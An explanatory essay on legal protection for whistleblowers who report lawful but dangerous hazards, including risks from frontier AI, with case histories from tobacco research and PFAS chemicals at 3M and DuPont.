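# Protecting people who disclose lawful but dangerous hazards before regulation exists

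## Why a danger that breaks no law is hard to report

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger found at work to a manager, a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public. Many legal systems forbid employers to punish people for at least some of these reports, and the reports covered are called protected disclosures. These protections usually cover fewer people than the everyday idea of a whistleblower does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group prepared for the state's governor, defines whistleblower protections as safeguards for people who report "misconduct, illegal activities, fraud, or other wrongdoing". Someone who has found a serious danger but no wrongdoing does not obviously fit that definition.

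A lawful hazard is a serious threat to the public from conduct that no law in force forbids. Tobacco, the long-lasting industrial chemicals called PFAS, early genetic engineering and lightly regulated finance all produced such hazards. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that advanced AI was producing more. They called ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient because these "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated".

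Insiders are often the first to know about a problem. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites a finding that whistleblowers in other industries expose 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. But fraud is already illegal, and the law invites people to report it, so the figure doesn't show how often insiders report lawful hazards.

### Employment at will and retaliation

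Every US state except Montana allows at-will employment, according to the US government's *Termination guidance for employers*. Either side may then end the job at any time, for any legal reason or for none, so a whistleblower employed at will needs a specific rule that makes her dismissal unlawful. Most other countries let employers dismiss people only for cause, according to *The At-Will Presumption*, from the National Conference of State Legislatures. A whistleblower there can at least demand a reason, although a breach of confidence may itself be one.

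The government guidance lists retaliation for reporting "illegal or unsafe workplace practices" among the forbidden reasons, but workplace safety law is about dangers to workers, not dangers that a product poses to strangers. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default. Congress has instead passed separate protections for particular industries and subjects, such as railways and food.

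Retaliation is any harm done to a person because of a report. Dismissal is the plainest form, but it can also be demotion, harassment, withheld promotion, a lawsuit or the loss of shares. A foreign employee who loses a job can also lose a visa. Employers seldom state their motive, so the Council of Europe's *Protection of Whistleblowers* (2014), a recommendation to its member states, proposes that the employer should have to prove an innocent motive once a whistleblower has shown reasonable grounds for suspecting retaliation.

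### The illegality test and the danger test

In the core case LawAI describes, an employee notices that her employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. If the employer could fire her for it, fewer people would come forward, so the public's interest in enforcing its laws justifies a limited interference with freedom of contract. This justification loses its main premise when no law has been broken. The result is the illegality test, which protects a report only if it concerns a suspected breach of law.

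The test also has practical advantages. A breach is comparatively easy to verify, because an investigator can compare the conduct with the text of the rule. A regulator can then respond with an order, a fine or a prosecution. Employers can tell in advance which reports they must tolerate, and judges do not have to decide how much risk the public should bear.

In California, an employee can sue for dismissal in violation of public policy only if that policy is "tethered to" a constitutional or statutory provision. The California Supreme Court gave its reasons in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998), saying that public policy is "notoriously resistant to precise definition" and that judges should defer to the legislature. Richard Green had inspected aircraft parts for a company that supplied Boeing, and he complained to managers and the company president that it was shipping parts that had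 failed inspection. He later lost his job when the company shut its night shift, citing a fall in orders, although it kept some less experienced inspectors. The company argued that it could lawfully have dismissed him even because of his complaints, since no statute specifically prohibited its practices. The court let his claim go ahead because federal aviation safety regulations, issued under a statute, supplied the public policy that his dismissal might have violated. On that reasoning, an inspector who made the same complaints about equally dangerous goods in an unregulated industry would have had no such provision to support his claim.

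Laws that use the illegality test often protect employees who make an honest mistake about whether the law was broken. California's general whistleblower statute requires only reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation. An employee who knows the law well enough to see that it doesn't cover a hazard may therefore have no protection, even though a reasonable but mistaken belief that her employer was breaking the law would have protected her.

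Illegality is also not always as easy to verify as supporters of the test assume. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives the example of Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. Its legality was unclear at first, and by the time courts had settled the question, new services with slightly different technology had appeared. Lower courts found those lawful, but the Supreme Court reversed the decisions in 2005. An employee deciding in 2001 whether to report such a service would have had to guess whether it was illegal.

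The alternative is a danger test, which protects a report of serious danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. American federal employees have long been protected when they disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and Illinois and New York extend similar protection to private employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that courts have not read the federal phrase as requiring a catastrophe. The Council of Europe defines a whistleblower as anyone who reports "a threat or harm to the public interest" learned of through work. Under its principles, a person who had reasonable grounds should keep protection even if the threat never materialises. However, those principles are advice to governments, and an employee cannot sue under them.

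The main objection to the danger test is that danger is hard to prove. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that the nature and timing of AI risks may be extremely hard to determine in advance and that experts assess them very differently, so an employee could struggle to show a "substantial and specific" danger. The paper cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would protect more warnings, but also more weak ones. Bullock and Arnold worry that too broad a law would let disgruntled employees pass technical secrets to competitors. They prefer the stricter wording, but concede that it probably won't protect warnings about highly speculative harms.

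Much depends on how a court reads "specific". An engineer may be able to describe exactly what a system did in a test, who could misuse the result and whom it would hurt, and still have no idea whether the chance of an attack this year is one in ten or one in a thousand. She has a good case if "specific" means concrete, but a poor one if it requires a probability.

### Why the rule comes after the hazard

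Some of the delay comes from ordinary scientific uncertainty. Legislators hesitate to forbid something while experts disagree about whether it is dangerous, and early evidence rarely resolves the disagreement.

The firm also tends to hold the best evidence. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* states that AI companies have substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but only weak obligations to share some of it with governments. Bloch-Wehba (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing*, finds the same imbalance across the technology industry, where leaks have become a crucial source of information for lawmakers and regulators. The illegality test makes this worse because government needs inside knowledge to write a rule, but the people who have that knowledge are protected only once the rule exists.

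Even when someone reports a lawful danger, the report may not reach anyone with the power to act on it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of California's 2025 law on frontier AI, found that the state's Attorney General, who can receive reports of catastrophic risk, had no clear mandate to intervene where nobody had broken a law. It also found that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over such risks. Protecting whistleblowers does not solve this problem. The Council of Europe cites disasters where investigators later found that staff had raised concerns early enough to prevent the damage, but their organisations had ignored them.

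### Five questions for any protection law

Whether a law protects a report depends on more than whether it covers dangers or only illegal acts. Gantt, in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, lists the decisions legislators have to make about which workers, disclosures and channels to protect, and adds the trade-off with companies' trade secrets. LawAI also examines remedies. A report that does well on four of these five questions can still fail on the fifth.

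| Question | A report that fails on this point alone |
|---|---|
| Whom does the law cover? | An outside contractor finds the problem, and the law covers only employees. |
| What may the report be about? | An employee proves a grave danger but can name no law that the company has broken. |
| Who may receive it? | An employee goes to a newspaper, and the law covers only reports to managers and public authorities. |
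| What confidential material may it contain? | An employee warns the right agency but attaches secret source code that the law does not let her share. |
| What remedy follows retaliation? | An employee wins back her lost salary, but not the shares that made up half her pay. |

Small differences in a statute's wording decide such cases. When Green sued, California's whistleblower statute did not help him because it protected reports to public agencies, and he had complained only to his employer. The statute now covers internal reports too.

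The fourth question involves areas of law that have little to do with employment. A confidentiality agreement is a contract that forbids sharing an employer's information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the employer, even with facts that are already public. LawAI notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce such contracts against genuine whistleblowers, but that even an unenforceable contract can deter people, because few want to be the test case.

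Trade secret law can restrict disclosure even when no contract does. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Anyone who wrongfully discloses one risks a lawsuit or even prosecution. American federal law has an exception for confidential disclosures to officials or to a lawyer, but here too only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. An employment statute that protects reports of danger does not by itself remove this requirement from trade secret law. Some legal systems also recognise a public-interest defence, under which a person can argue that the disclosure's value to the public justified the breach of confidence.

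Remedies matter more than usual in AI because of how the companies pay. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data in which median total pay for engineers at the AI company Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. Sayidali and colleagues note that a court might treat shares in a private company as too speculative to value. An employee could then win her case and still not recover a large part of the compensation she lost.

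### The tester

In a hypothetical case, a safety tester in California works for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models (each statute sets its own threshold). She tests what a new model would do for someone with bad intentions. She concludes that if an attacker bypassed its safeguards, the model would substantially help them disable hospital networks, and that about 30 deaths could plausibly result. She tells her managers, who overrule her. The company follows its published safety policy throughout and breaks no law.

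In version A, the company is about to release the model. In version B, it uses the model only inside the company.

Bullock and Arnold imagine a similar situation, in which a company releases a model that can carry out devastating cyberattacks, with safeguards that its employees think are easy to circumvent. They consider it highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law, and they doubt that an employee fired for confidentially reporting it to the government would have any legal recourse. Their company also misrepresents its test results in public, which could give a prosecutor a basis for a case. The tester has less evidence of wrongdoing to report, because her company has not lied.

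The toll of about 30 deaths falls short of the threshold in California's 2025 AI law, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. This assumes that injuries and costs would not reach those figures either. Some proposals would also protect reports of broken promises, but her company has followed its own policy. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, for example, lists violations of a company's public commitments alongside illegality and significant risk to the public. Commenting on a draft of the California report, LawAI argued that protection should cover risks to public safety even where the company has violated no policy, as in her case. Finding dangers is also what the company pays her for, and Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that such a person was "merely doing their job" and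 so made no protected disclosure.

The two versions differ in who else could warn of the danger. After a release, outside researchers can probe the model and may find what she found. If the model stays inside the company, only staff and people the company lets in can see it, so her warning may be the only one. The danger is also less direct in version B, because an attacker would have to be an insider or first gain access to the model, which could make the danger harder to call "specific".

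The tester has one colleague in the company's London office and another in Dublin who worked on the same evaluation and know what she knows. Suppose all three send the same memo to a public authority and the company dismisses them for it. The tester would have to find an exception to employment at will under California or federal law. Her London colleague would turn to British employment law, and her Dublin colleague to Irish law and the European Union rules it implements.

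## How tobacco research reached courts and Congress

In 1994 Americans could lawfully make and sell cigarettes with almost no rules on their contents. Congress required health warnings on packets. Manufacturers published tar and nicotine yields in advertisements and sent the health department a yearly list of ingredients, but no law required them to disclose what their own scientists had learned about nicotine. *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994), in the Los Angeles Times, called cigarettes "virtually unregulated" compared with food, drugs and nearly everything else on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just begun to argue that it could regulate them as drugs. William Campbell, the chief executive of Philip Morris, told a congressional hearing that the FDA and the courts had rejected that idea several times, according to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine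 and Tobacco*.

Scientists and legal staff who had promised secrecy held much of the industry's knowledge about nicotine. It came out in three ways. Two Philip Morris scientists testified to Congress after the company released them from their promise, a paralegal copied a client's papers, and a former head of research gave evidence under a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents.

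### The rat laboratory at Philip Morris

The psychologist Victor DeNoble joined Philip Morris in Richmond, Virginia, in April 1980 to set up a laboratory to study nicotine's effects on the brain. The company wanted a slightly altered molecule that would keep nicotine's rewarding effect without straining the heart. DeNoble described the work in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, his sworn evidence in a later federal lawsuit against the industry.

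To test whether a substance was rewarding, DeNoble, his colleague Paul Mele and their assistants ran a line into a rat's vein and put the rat in a chamber with two levers. One lever did nothing, and the other delivered a dose of the substance. If the rat pressed the second lever more often and kept doing so, the substance was a reinforcer, meaning something an animal will work to get. Earlier researchers had combined nicotine with food, which made it hard to tell which one the rats wanted. DeNoble's group left out the food and delivered each dose in three or four seconds instead of eleven to thirteen, and the rats still pressed for nicotine. The rats stopped when given a drug that blocks nicotine in the brain, but continued when given one that blocks it only in the rest of the body.

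The study used about 18 rats and found nicotine to be a weak reinforcer compared with cocaine. DeNoble had written memos telling managers that a reinforcer is not necessarily addictive. In other experiments, his rats behaved normally when he took the nicotine away. He recalled that this was the only study the company encouraged him to publish.

Philip Morris approved the lever paper in January 1983, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it for publication that September. In July managers told DeNoble to withdraw it. He had presented the work to executives in New York late the previous year, and one had asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". Lawyers then spent about six months reviewing and copying the laboratory's records. In November 1983 a company lawyer asked DeNoble whether a government agency would use the same test to demonstrate addiction,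 and he said it was the exact procedure. On 5 April 1984 his manager told him to end the experiments and kill the animals. DeNoble testified that he was told this was because the work conflicted with the industry's position in litigation.

DeNoble's confidentiality agreement had no end date. In 1985 he asked Philip Morris for permission to publish, and the company refused. He and Mele presented some of the research at conferences in 1986 anyway, and a company lawyer warned in a letter that any further breach "will result in action being taken". One paper had already gone to press, but DeNoble withdrew the lever study from the journal a second time, and the company did not sue him.

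DeNoble had already sent a draft of the manuscript to Jack Henningfield, a friend from his postdoctoral years who became a government addiction researcher, so a copy existed outside the company. FDA investigators contacted DeNoble in February 1994, and he told them about his secrecy agreement. In March he met staff of Henry Waxman, who chaired the House subcommittee on health. The FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, disclosed the study's existence to the subcommittee on 25 March, and Waxman released the study six days later, as the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported.

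Philip Morris denied suppressing anything. Campbell told the subcommittee on 14 April that DeNoble had published other papers, that outside researchers had shown by 1981 that nicotine was a reinforcer, and that the manuscript did not conclude that nicotine was addictive. He was right about the manuscript, but that doesn't explain why the company blocked it. Henningfield thought the withdrawal had set the field back six years, according to Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of 83 study on nicotine*.

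At the same hearing, seven chief executives said under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Subcommittee members pressed them to hand over their animal research, and Waxman's side threatened a subpoena when one executive tried to withhold trade secrets. Philip Morris released DeNoble and Mele from their agreements, and they testified on 28 April. The Roanoke Times (1994) reported that they described animals arriving at the laboratory by night and a company representative photographing one of the two men at a conference. A Philip Morris vice-president replied that every industrial laboratory keeps secrets for competitive reasons.

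### The papers Merrell Williams copied

Merrell Williams was a paralegal at a Louisville law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, the third-largest American tobacco company. While indexing the client's confidential documents, he secretly copied thousands of pages. He had heart trouble and blamed smoking for it. The firm sued him in a Kentucky court in September 1993, and the court ordered him not to disclose what he had taken.

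Copies reached Congress and the press the following spring. In May 1994 a box of 4,000 pages also arrived at the office of Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. According to PBS, the sender was listed as "Mr. Butts", a cartoon character who tries to talk children into smoking.

On 17 May 1994, Brown & Williamson obtained subpoenas against Waxman, his fellow congressman Ron Wyden and several news organisations to find out who held the papers and how they had got them. In *Maddox v. Williams*, the federal judge Harold Greene (1994) quashed the subpoenas against the congressmen, and an appeals court agreed in August 1995. The Constitution protects members of Congress from having to answer in court for their legislative work, and the judges applied that protection even though Williams had taken the papers without permission.

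The company also sued the university to get the documents back. In May 1995 a San Francisco judge refused, partly because the contents were already widely known and concerned public health. California's Supreme Court declined to intervene, and on 1 July the university library put the documents online. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* published articles about them on 19 July. One, *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995), found that between 1962 and 1984 staff at Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco, consistently treated nicotine as the drug that explained why people smoke. In the early years company officials wrote explicitly about addiction.

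These rulings protected the people who received the papers but not Williams, and the Kentucky case against him continued. He had obtained material that a subpoena might not have produced, because a company can usually withhold confidential communications with its lawyers.

### Jeffrey Wigand and the Mississippi deposition

Jeffrey Wigand was Brown & Williamson's head of research from 1989 until the company dismissed him in March 1993. Later that year it sued him, alleging that he had broken the terms of his severance, and he signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement to keep his benefits, including his family's health insurance.

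In 1995 he gave an interview to the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. CBS managers stopped the broadcast because they were "worried about the possibility of a multibillion dollar lawsuit", according to the programme's transcript in the Congressional Record (1996). They feared a claim for tortious interference, which means inducing someone to break a contract. Truth is a defence to libel, but it would have been little help against this claim, because the agreement covered accurate company secrets.

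Brown & Williamson sued Wigand again in November 1995, alleging that he had given "competitively sensitive" information to *60 Minutes*, and a Kentucky judge ordered him not to disclose any. Lawyers for Mississippi, which was suing the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, subpoenaed him, and a Mississippi judge ruled that the Kentucky order had no force there. Wigand gave a sworn pretrial deposition in Pascagoula on 29 November. The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* (1995) reported that Kentucky's Court of Appeals upheld the order the same day and that he faced a contempt hearing in January. Kentucky's Supreme Court then suspended the order while it considered his appeal.

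Wigand testified that Brown & Williamson's chief executive, one of the seven who had sworn that nicotine was not addictive, used to say the company was in the nicotine delivery business. The *Wall Street Journal* published the deposition in late January 1996. With the testimony already public, CBS broadcast the interview on 4 February.

Brown & Williamson had also hired a public relations consultant to give reporters damaging information about Wigand. PR News' *Mississippi Attorney General Seeks Deposition from New York PR* describes a dossier of several hundred pages on his alleged misconduct. The *Wall Street Journal* examined the accusations and found "scant evidence" for many. The company dropped its lawsuit as part of a settlement between the industry and the states in June 1997, so no court decided whether Wigand owed it damages.

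### Why confidentiality agreements gave way

Courts generally will not let private agreements keep evidence from a court or Congress, so a witness under subpoena can answer questions that she could not safely discuss elsewhere. A judge may still seal trade secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* (2012), Congress can enforce its own subpoenas in three ways: detain the witness on its own authority, which it has not done for decades, refer the case for prosecution, or ask a court to order compliance.

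Wigand's case is the only one in which a subpoena overrode a contract against the company's will. Philip Morris chose to release DeNoble and Mele, so nobody had to rule on their agreements. It probably had little to gain by refusing, since the subcommittee could have subpoenaed both men and a refusal would have looked like concealment.

Compelling witnesses to testify also protects them only for what they say in that testimony. Brown & Williamson based its suit on the *60 Minutes* interview, which Wigand had given voluntarily, and he still needed lawyers. CBS agreed to pay his legal costs, but few witnesses have that kind of support.

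Someone with the power to issue a subpoena has to know whom to ask. DeNoble's draft had survived in a friend's files, and Mississippi had a lawsuit under way. Political support can also disappear. Waxman lost his chairmanship after the Republicans won the House in November 1994, and by July 1995 he complained that Congress had apparently stopped its investigation. According to the Congressional Record (1995), he could no longer call Philip Morris's staff as witnesses, and the company had refused him most of the documents he wanted. He used a speech on the House floor to publish what he had found.

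DeNoble, Mele, Williams and Wigand had all left their jobs before they spoke out, so their cases don't show what would have happened to a current employee. A subpoena would largely protect the tester from a lawsuit over her testimony, but whether the company could then dismiss her would depend on employment law. She might also wait a long time for the subpoena. Mississippi could sue because it had already paid for years of smokers' illnesses, whereas her company's model has not yet hurt anyone. There is probably no lawsuit in which she could testify, so a legislative committee would have to call her. In version A, a committee might hear about the release and ask to question the company's testers, but in version B it may not know that the model exists.

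### Settlements, a lost case and a new law

Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in May 1994, and more than 40 states followed. On 20 June 1997 the companies agreed to pay $368.5 billion in return for limits on their liability, but Congress never passed the legislation the deal required. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota then settled separately for a total of about $40 billion. In November 1998 the other 46 states accepted roughly $206 billion over 25 years.

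The settlements and the lawsuits behind them also forced the companies to publish their files, including about 33 million pages that the 1998 agreement required them to put online. The University of California's collection, which began with Glantz's box, grew to millions of documents. Papers released since then have supported parts of DeNoble's account. SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only* describes a draft in which an industry law firm analysed his and Mele's experiments for Philip Morris.

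Regulation took longer. In August 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes, relying heavily on evidence that the companies knew nicotine was addictive and designed their products accordingly. The industry sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* that Congress had not given the agency that power. The majority accepted that tobacco was perhaps the most significant threat to public health in the United States, but held that the FDA could not regulate it without authority from Congress, however serious the danger.

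The Justice Department sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law written mainly for organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. She ordered them to stop using terms such as "light" and "low tar" and to publish corrections, and she later extended their duty to keep documents public until 2021. The government had asked for $130 billion for programmes to help people quit, then cut this to $14.5 billion, as California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reports. It won none of the money. An appeals court had already limited the judge to measures that would prevent future violations.

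Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of June 2009, 25 years after Philip Morris closed DeNoble's laboratory. The agency can order companies to reduce nicotine, but it may not ban all cigarettes or require companies to remove nicotine entirely.

### Was it really a lawful hazard?

One objection, based on the racketeering judgment, is that if the companies were committing fraud, their scientists were witnesses to a breach of law, and a statute that used the illegality test could have protected them. During DeNoble's testimony, government lawyers asked whether each of the company's letters to him had come by mail. Their racketeering case depended on proving mail and wire fraud, so the threats that kept him quiet might have counted as evidence.

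The objection is strongest in Wigand's case. By 1995 he could compare what his former chief executive had said at work with the man's sworn testimony to Congress, and the Justice Department was investigating the executives for perjury. The department never charged them, but a reasonable person could have suspected a crime.

DeNoble was in a much weaker position in 1984. He knew the results of his rat experiments and could see that the company was hiding them, but keeping research secret is not in itself fraud. To report a crime, he would have had to connect his results to other people's public statements and to a legal theory that no court would accept against the industry for another 22 years. His own evidence also did not prove addiction. Much of what later persuaded the judge came from documents the companies were still keeping secret, so an illegality test would have required him to recognise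 a fraud before the documents needed to prove it were available.

The objection does show how much the outcome depended on the companies' lies. Lawyers' files are normally confidential, but courts can open them if a client used its lawyers to further a crime or fraud. Minnesota used that exception to obtain many of the industry's most damaging papers. The Justice Department's case also depended on deception. If the companies had never denied that nicotine was addictive, their cigarettes would have been just as dangerous, but most of these legal tools would have been unavailable. The tester's company is closer to that hypothetical.

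## PFAS and the duty to report a chemical risk

The tobacco companies lied in public, whereas the makers of PFAS mostly kept quiet about what they knew. But since 1977, American chemical companies have had a duty to tell the government about serious risks they discover, so keeping quiet could break the law.

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are synthetic chemicals with carbon atoms bonded to fluorine. They repel oil and water, withstand heat and last so long that people call them "forever chemicals". The Minnesota manufacturer 3M began mass-producing them after the Second World War. One of them, PFOS, went into firefighting foam, and ingredients of the stain repellent Scotchgard turned into PFOS in the body. 3M sold another, PFOA, to the chemical company DuPont, which used it to make Teflon.

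All of this was lawful. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical, but PFOS and PFOA were already in commerce and counted as existing chemicals. EPA had to make a rule to restrict them, and it did not propose one for 3M's products until October 2000.

### Section 8(e)

Section 8(e) of the Act requires a company to "immediately inform" the head of EPA when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical "presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment". The company is exempt if it knows that the agency already has the information. The duty applies even if the company has not exceeded any limit and nobody has proved harm.

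EPA issued guidance on this duty in 1978 and published a revised version in the Federal Register (2003). Companies must judge whether a risk is substantial by how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur, without considering the chemical's economic benefits. For cancer, birth defects and death, EPA gives little weight to exposure because it treats the chemical's presence on the market as sufficient evidence of exposure. Companies must report contamination of water or soil only if the chemical is known to cause serious harm and significant exposure has occurred or is likely.

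The duty also binds individual employees who are "capable of appreciating the significance" of what they have learned. A company can relieve them of it by setting up and publicising an internal procedure, which should tell staff what to report and to whom, and warn them of the federal penalties for not reporting. The company should then tell each person who reports, in writing, whether it passed the information to EPA and, if it did not, that they have a protected right to go to the agency themselves. An employee who has used such a procedure has met the duty, although the officials in charge remain personally liable. Where no procedure exists, telling a manager is not enough, and the employee's duty lasts until EPA has the information. The statute binds companies, but the guidance itself does not, as EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)* explains.

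Under section 23 of the Act, an employer may not dismiss or otherwise discriminate against an employee for taking part in a proceeding under the Act, or in any other action to carry out its purposes. She has 30 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate her and pay lost wages and damages. Confidentiality is also less of an obstacle than usual, because EPA may publish health and safety information even if the company calls it confidential, except for details of manufacturing processes and the proportions of mixtures.

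### Blood tests at 3M

3M had evidence of danger soon after the duty took effect. ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024) describes how company scientists fed animals PFOS every day in the late 1970s. A dose of about 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight killed half the rats, and 4.5 milligrams per kilogram could kill a monkey within weeks. Consumers would swallow far less, but a 1979 internal report called PFOS "certainly more toxic than anticipated" and recommended longer studies.

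Two academic scientists, Donald Taves and Warren Guy, found a fluorochemical in human blood and asked 3M whether Scotchgard might be the source. Richard Newmark, a 3M chemist, confirmed that the chemical was PFOS. He later told a colleague, Kris Hansen, that company lawyers had urged his laboratory not to admit this.

Hansen knew nothing of this in 1997, when her boss, Jim Johnson, asked her to check an odd result. An outside laboratory measuring PFOS in the blood of 3M's factory workers had used Red Cross blood as a clean comparison, but that blood seemed to contain PFOS too. Hansen tested blood from hundreds of people, obtained from more than a dozen blood banks, and found PFOS in every sample. Managers suggested that her equipment was contaminated, so she cleaned the laboratory, checked the syringes and tubes, and repeated the tests at the instrument maker's premises.

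She then looked for blood that should contain no PFOS. She detected no PFOS in some samples from rural China or in blood collected before 3M made the chemical, but Swedish samples from 1957 and 1971 did contain it. If her equipment had been contaminating the samples, all of them should have tested positive.

In early 1999 Hansen presented her findings to 3M's chief executive. She recalls that executives asked who had told her to do the research and whom she had informed. Afterwards, she says, her new boss, Dale Bacon, limited her to experiments that a supervisor had requested and told her not to ask what the results meant. Bacon told ProPublica that he did not remember the specifics.

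By then, 3M had reported her main finding without telling her. In May 1998 it notified EPA that it had measured PFOS in blood samples from around the country. It said the chemical caused no adverse effects at the levels found in its workers, and did not mention the animal experiments of the 1970s.

Hansen would have struggled to use section 8(e) herself. She was an expert in detecting chemicals, not in their toxicity, and her managers had told her that PFOS was harmless to factory workers, who had more of it in their blood. Other people at 3M had the toxicity data she lacked. EPA treats a company as knowing whatever any capable employee has learned, so 3M counted as knowing both her findings and the toxicity data.

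Johnson told ProPublica that he had found PFOS in the general public's blood in the late 1970s and knew that it accumulated in the body. He did not think it caused significant health problems, but he considered its presence "obviously bad" and argued against some uses. He went no further, partly out of loyalty and partly because he did not want to be fired. Section 23 was already law, so legal protection alone was not enough to make him speak. Hansen stayed at 3M until it eliminated her job in 2022, and she contacted a reporter three months later.

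### Rich Purdy's letter

On 28 March 1999 Rich Purdy, an environmental specialist at 3M, emailed his resignation to several managers and copied it to two EPA officials. In *Rich Purdy's resignation* (1999) he called PFOS "the most insidious pollutant since PCB". The 1976 Act had largely banned PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals.

One of Purdy's complaints concerned the May 1998 report. Just before sending it, 3M had found PFOS in the blood of eaglets too young to have eaten anything but fish their parents had caught in remote lakes. This implied that PFOS had spread far from any factory and was moving up the food chain. According to Purdy, 3M told EPA only that it had found PFOS in the blood of animals, which was true but "omits the most significant information".

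Purdy had also prepared a risk assessment that pointed to harm in sea mammals. 3M's internal committee for section 8(e) decisions wanted a more reliable measurement of PFOS in fish meal before it reconsidered his work. Three months later the company still had not produced one. The request was reasonable in itself, because Purdy's data were preliminary and he put the probability of harm at more than 100%, which cannot be literally right. However, section 8(e) does not let a company wait for certainty, and a committee that can always ask for another measurement can delay a report indefinitely.

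Purdy added that 3M had told project staff not to write down their thoughts or discuss the issues by email, because a court might later order the company to hand over the messages.

It is hard to tell how much Purdy's letter achieved. 3M and EPA signed an agreement for a company-wide audit in June 1999, but EPA's *Consent Agreement and Final Order* (2006) lists a disclosure under that audit from February 1998, so the two sides were probably already talking by then. In spring 2000 the agency asked 3M for its unpublished fluorochemical studies, and 3M handed over about 1,300 that year. In May 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and related products. Purdy had returned to the company for a while and, according to Minnesota Public Radio (2005), left three months before the announcement.

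### DuPont's data and Robert Bilott

DuPont's most important evidence reached EPA through a lawsuit about cattle. In 1981, 3M told DuPont and EPA that a study of pregnant rats suggested PFOA damaged the eyes of unborn pups. DuPont then looked at pregnancies among workers at Washington Works, its Teflon plant in West Virginia. Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, found the results in company documents. Of eight pregnancies, two produced babies with eye defects, one of whom also had a single nostril, and a third baby had PFOA in its umbilical cord blood.

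Eight pregnancies are too few to establish a cause, but the defects resembled those in the rats. DuPont moved women away from PFOA. It told employees that it knew of no evidence that the chemical had caused birth defects at the company, and it did not send the human data to EPA.

DuPont had set its own limit for PFOA in drinking water at one part per billion. Its tests of the public supply near the plant found 1.5 parts per billion in 1984 and 2.2 in 1988, according to Bilott (2001). DuPont then bought the land where the water district's wells stood, and the wells were moved about two miles away. In 1997 EPA asked DuPont for its "known toxicological information" on PFOA under a waste permit, and DuPont left the 1981 blood results out of its answer.

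Robert Bilott, a Cincinnati lawyer, represented the Tennants, a West Virginia family who believed that a DuPont landfill was killing their cattle. Their lawsuit forced DuPont to produce more than 110,000 pages. On 6 March 2001 Bilott wrote to EPA, the Justice Department and state officials, enclosing documents and asking them to regulate PFOA, which he called "essentially unregulated". His package gave EPA its first direct evidence that PFOA passes from a pregnant woman to her fetus, nearly 20 years after DuPont obtained that evidence.

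### What silence cost the companies

EPA filed a complaint against DuPont in July 2004. In December 2005 the company agreed to pay $10.25 million and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects to settle eight alleged violations, seven of them under section 8(e). The $10.25 million was the largest administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained.

The penalty could in theory have been far larger. In a memorandum on the settlement, EPA officials calculated a maximum of $183.8 million for the placental data alone, counting every day from June 1981 to March 2001, but doubted that they would get it (EPA, 2013). The figure would have fallen to $6.1 million if a judge had decided that DuPont's silence had not directly disrupted the agency's work, or to $16.6 million if the judge had counted only the five years before the complaint.

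Penalising DuPont for not reporting the water data was harder still, partly because of EPA's own decisions. In June 1991 the agency suspended its guidance on reporting contamination, which industry had found unclear, and it did not finish the replacement until June 2003. The statutory duty remained in force for those twelve years, but companies had no current guidance on when contamination triggered it. EPA had also offered companies reduced penalties if they searched their files and reported old studies. DuPont argued that this settlement programme covered the water data, and the judge said she had great difficulty making sense of the documents.

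DuPont admitted no liability and said it had interpreted the requirements differently, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). DuPont (2003) had argued in a letter to the agency that the mere presence of PFOA at the levels found did not indicate a substantial risk.

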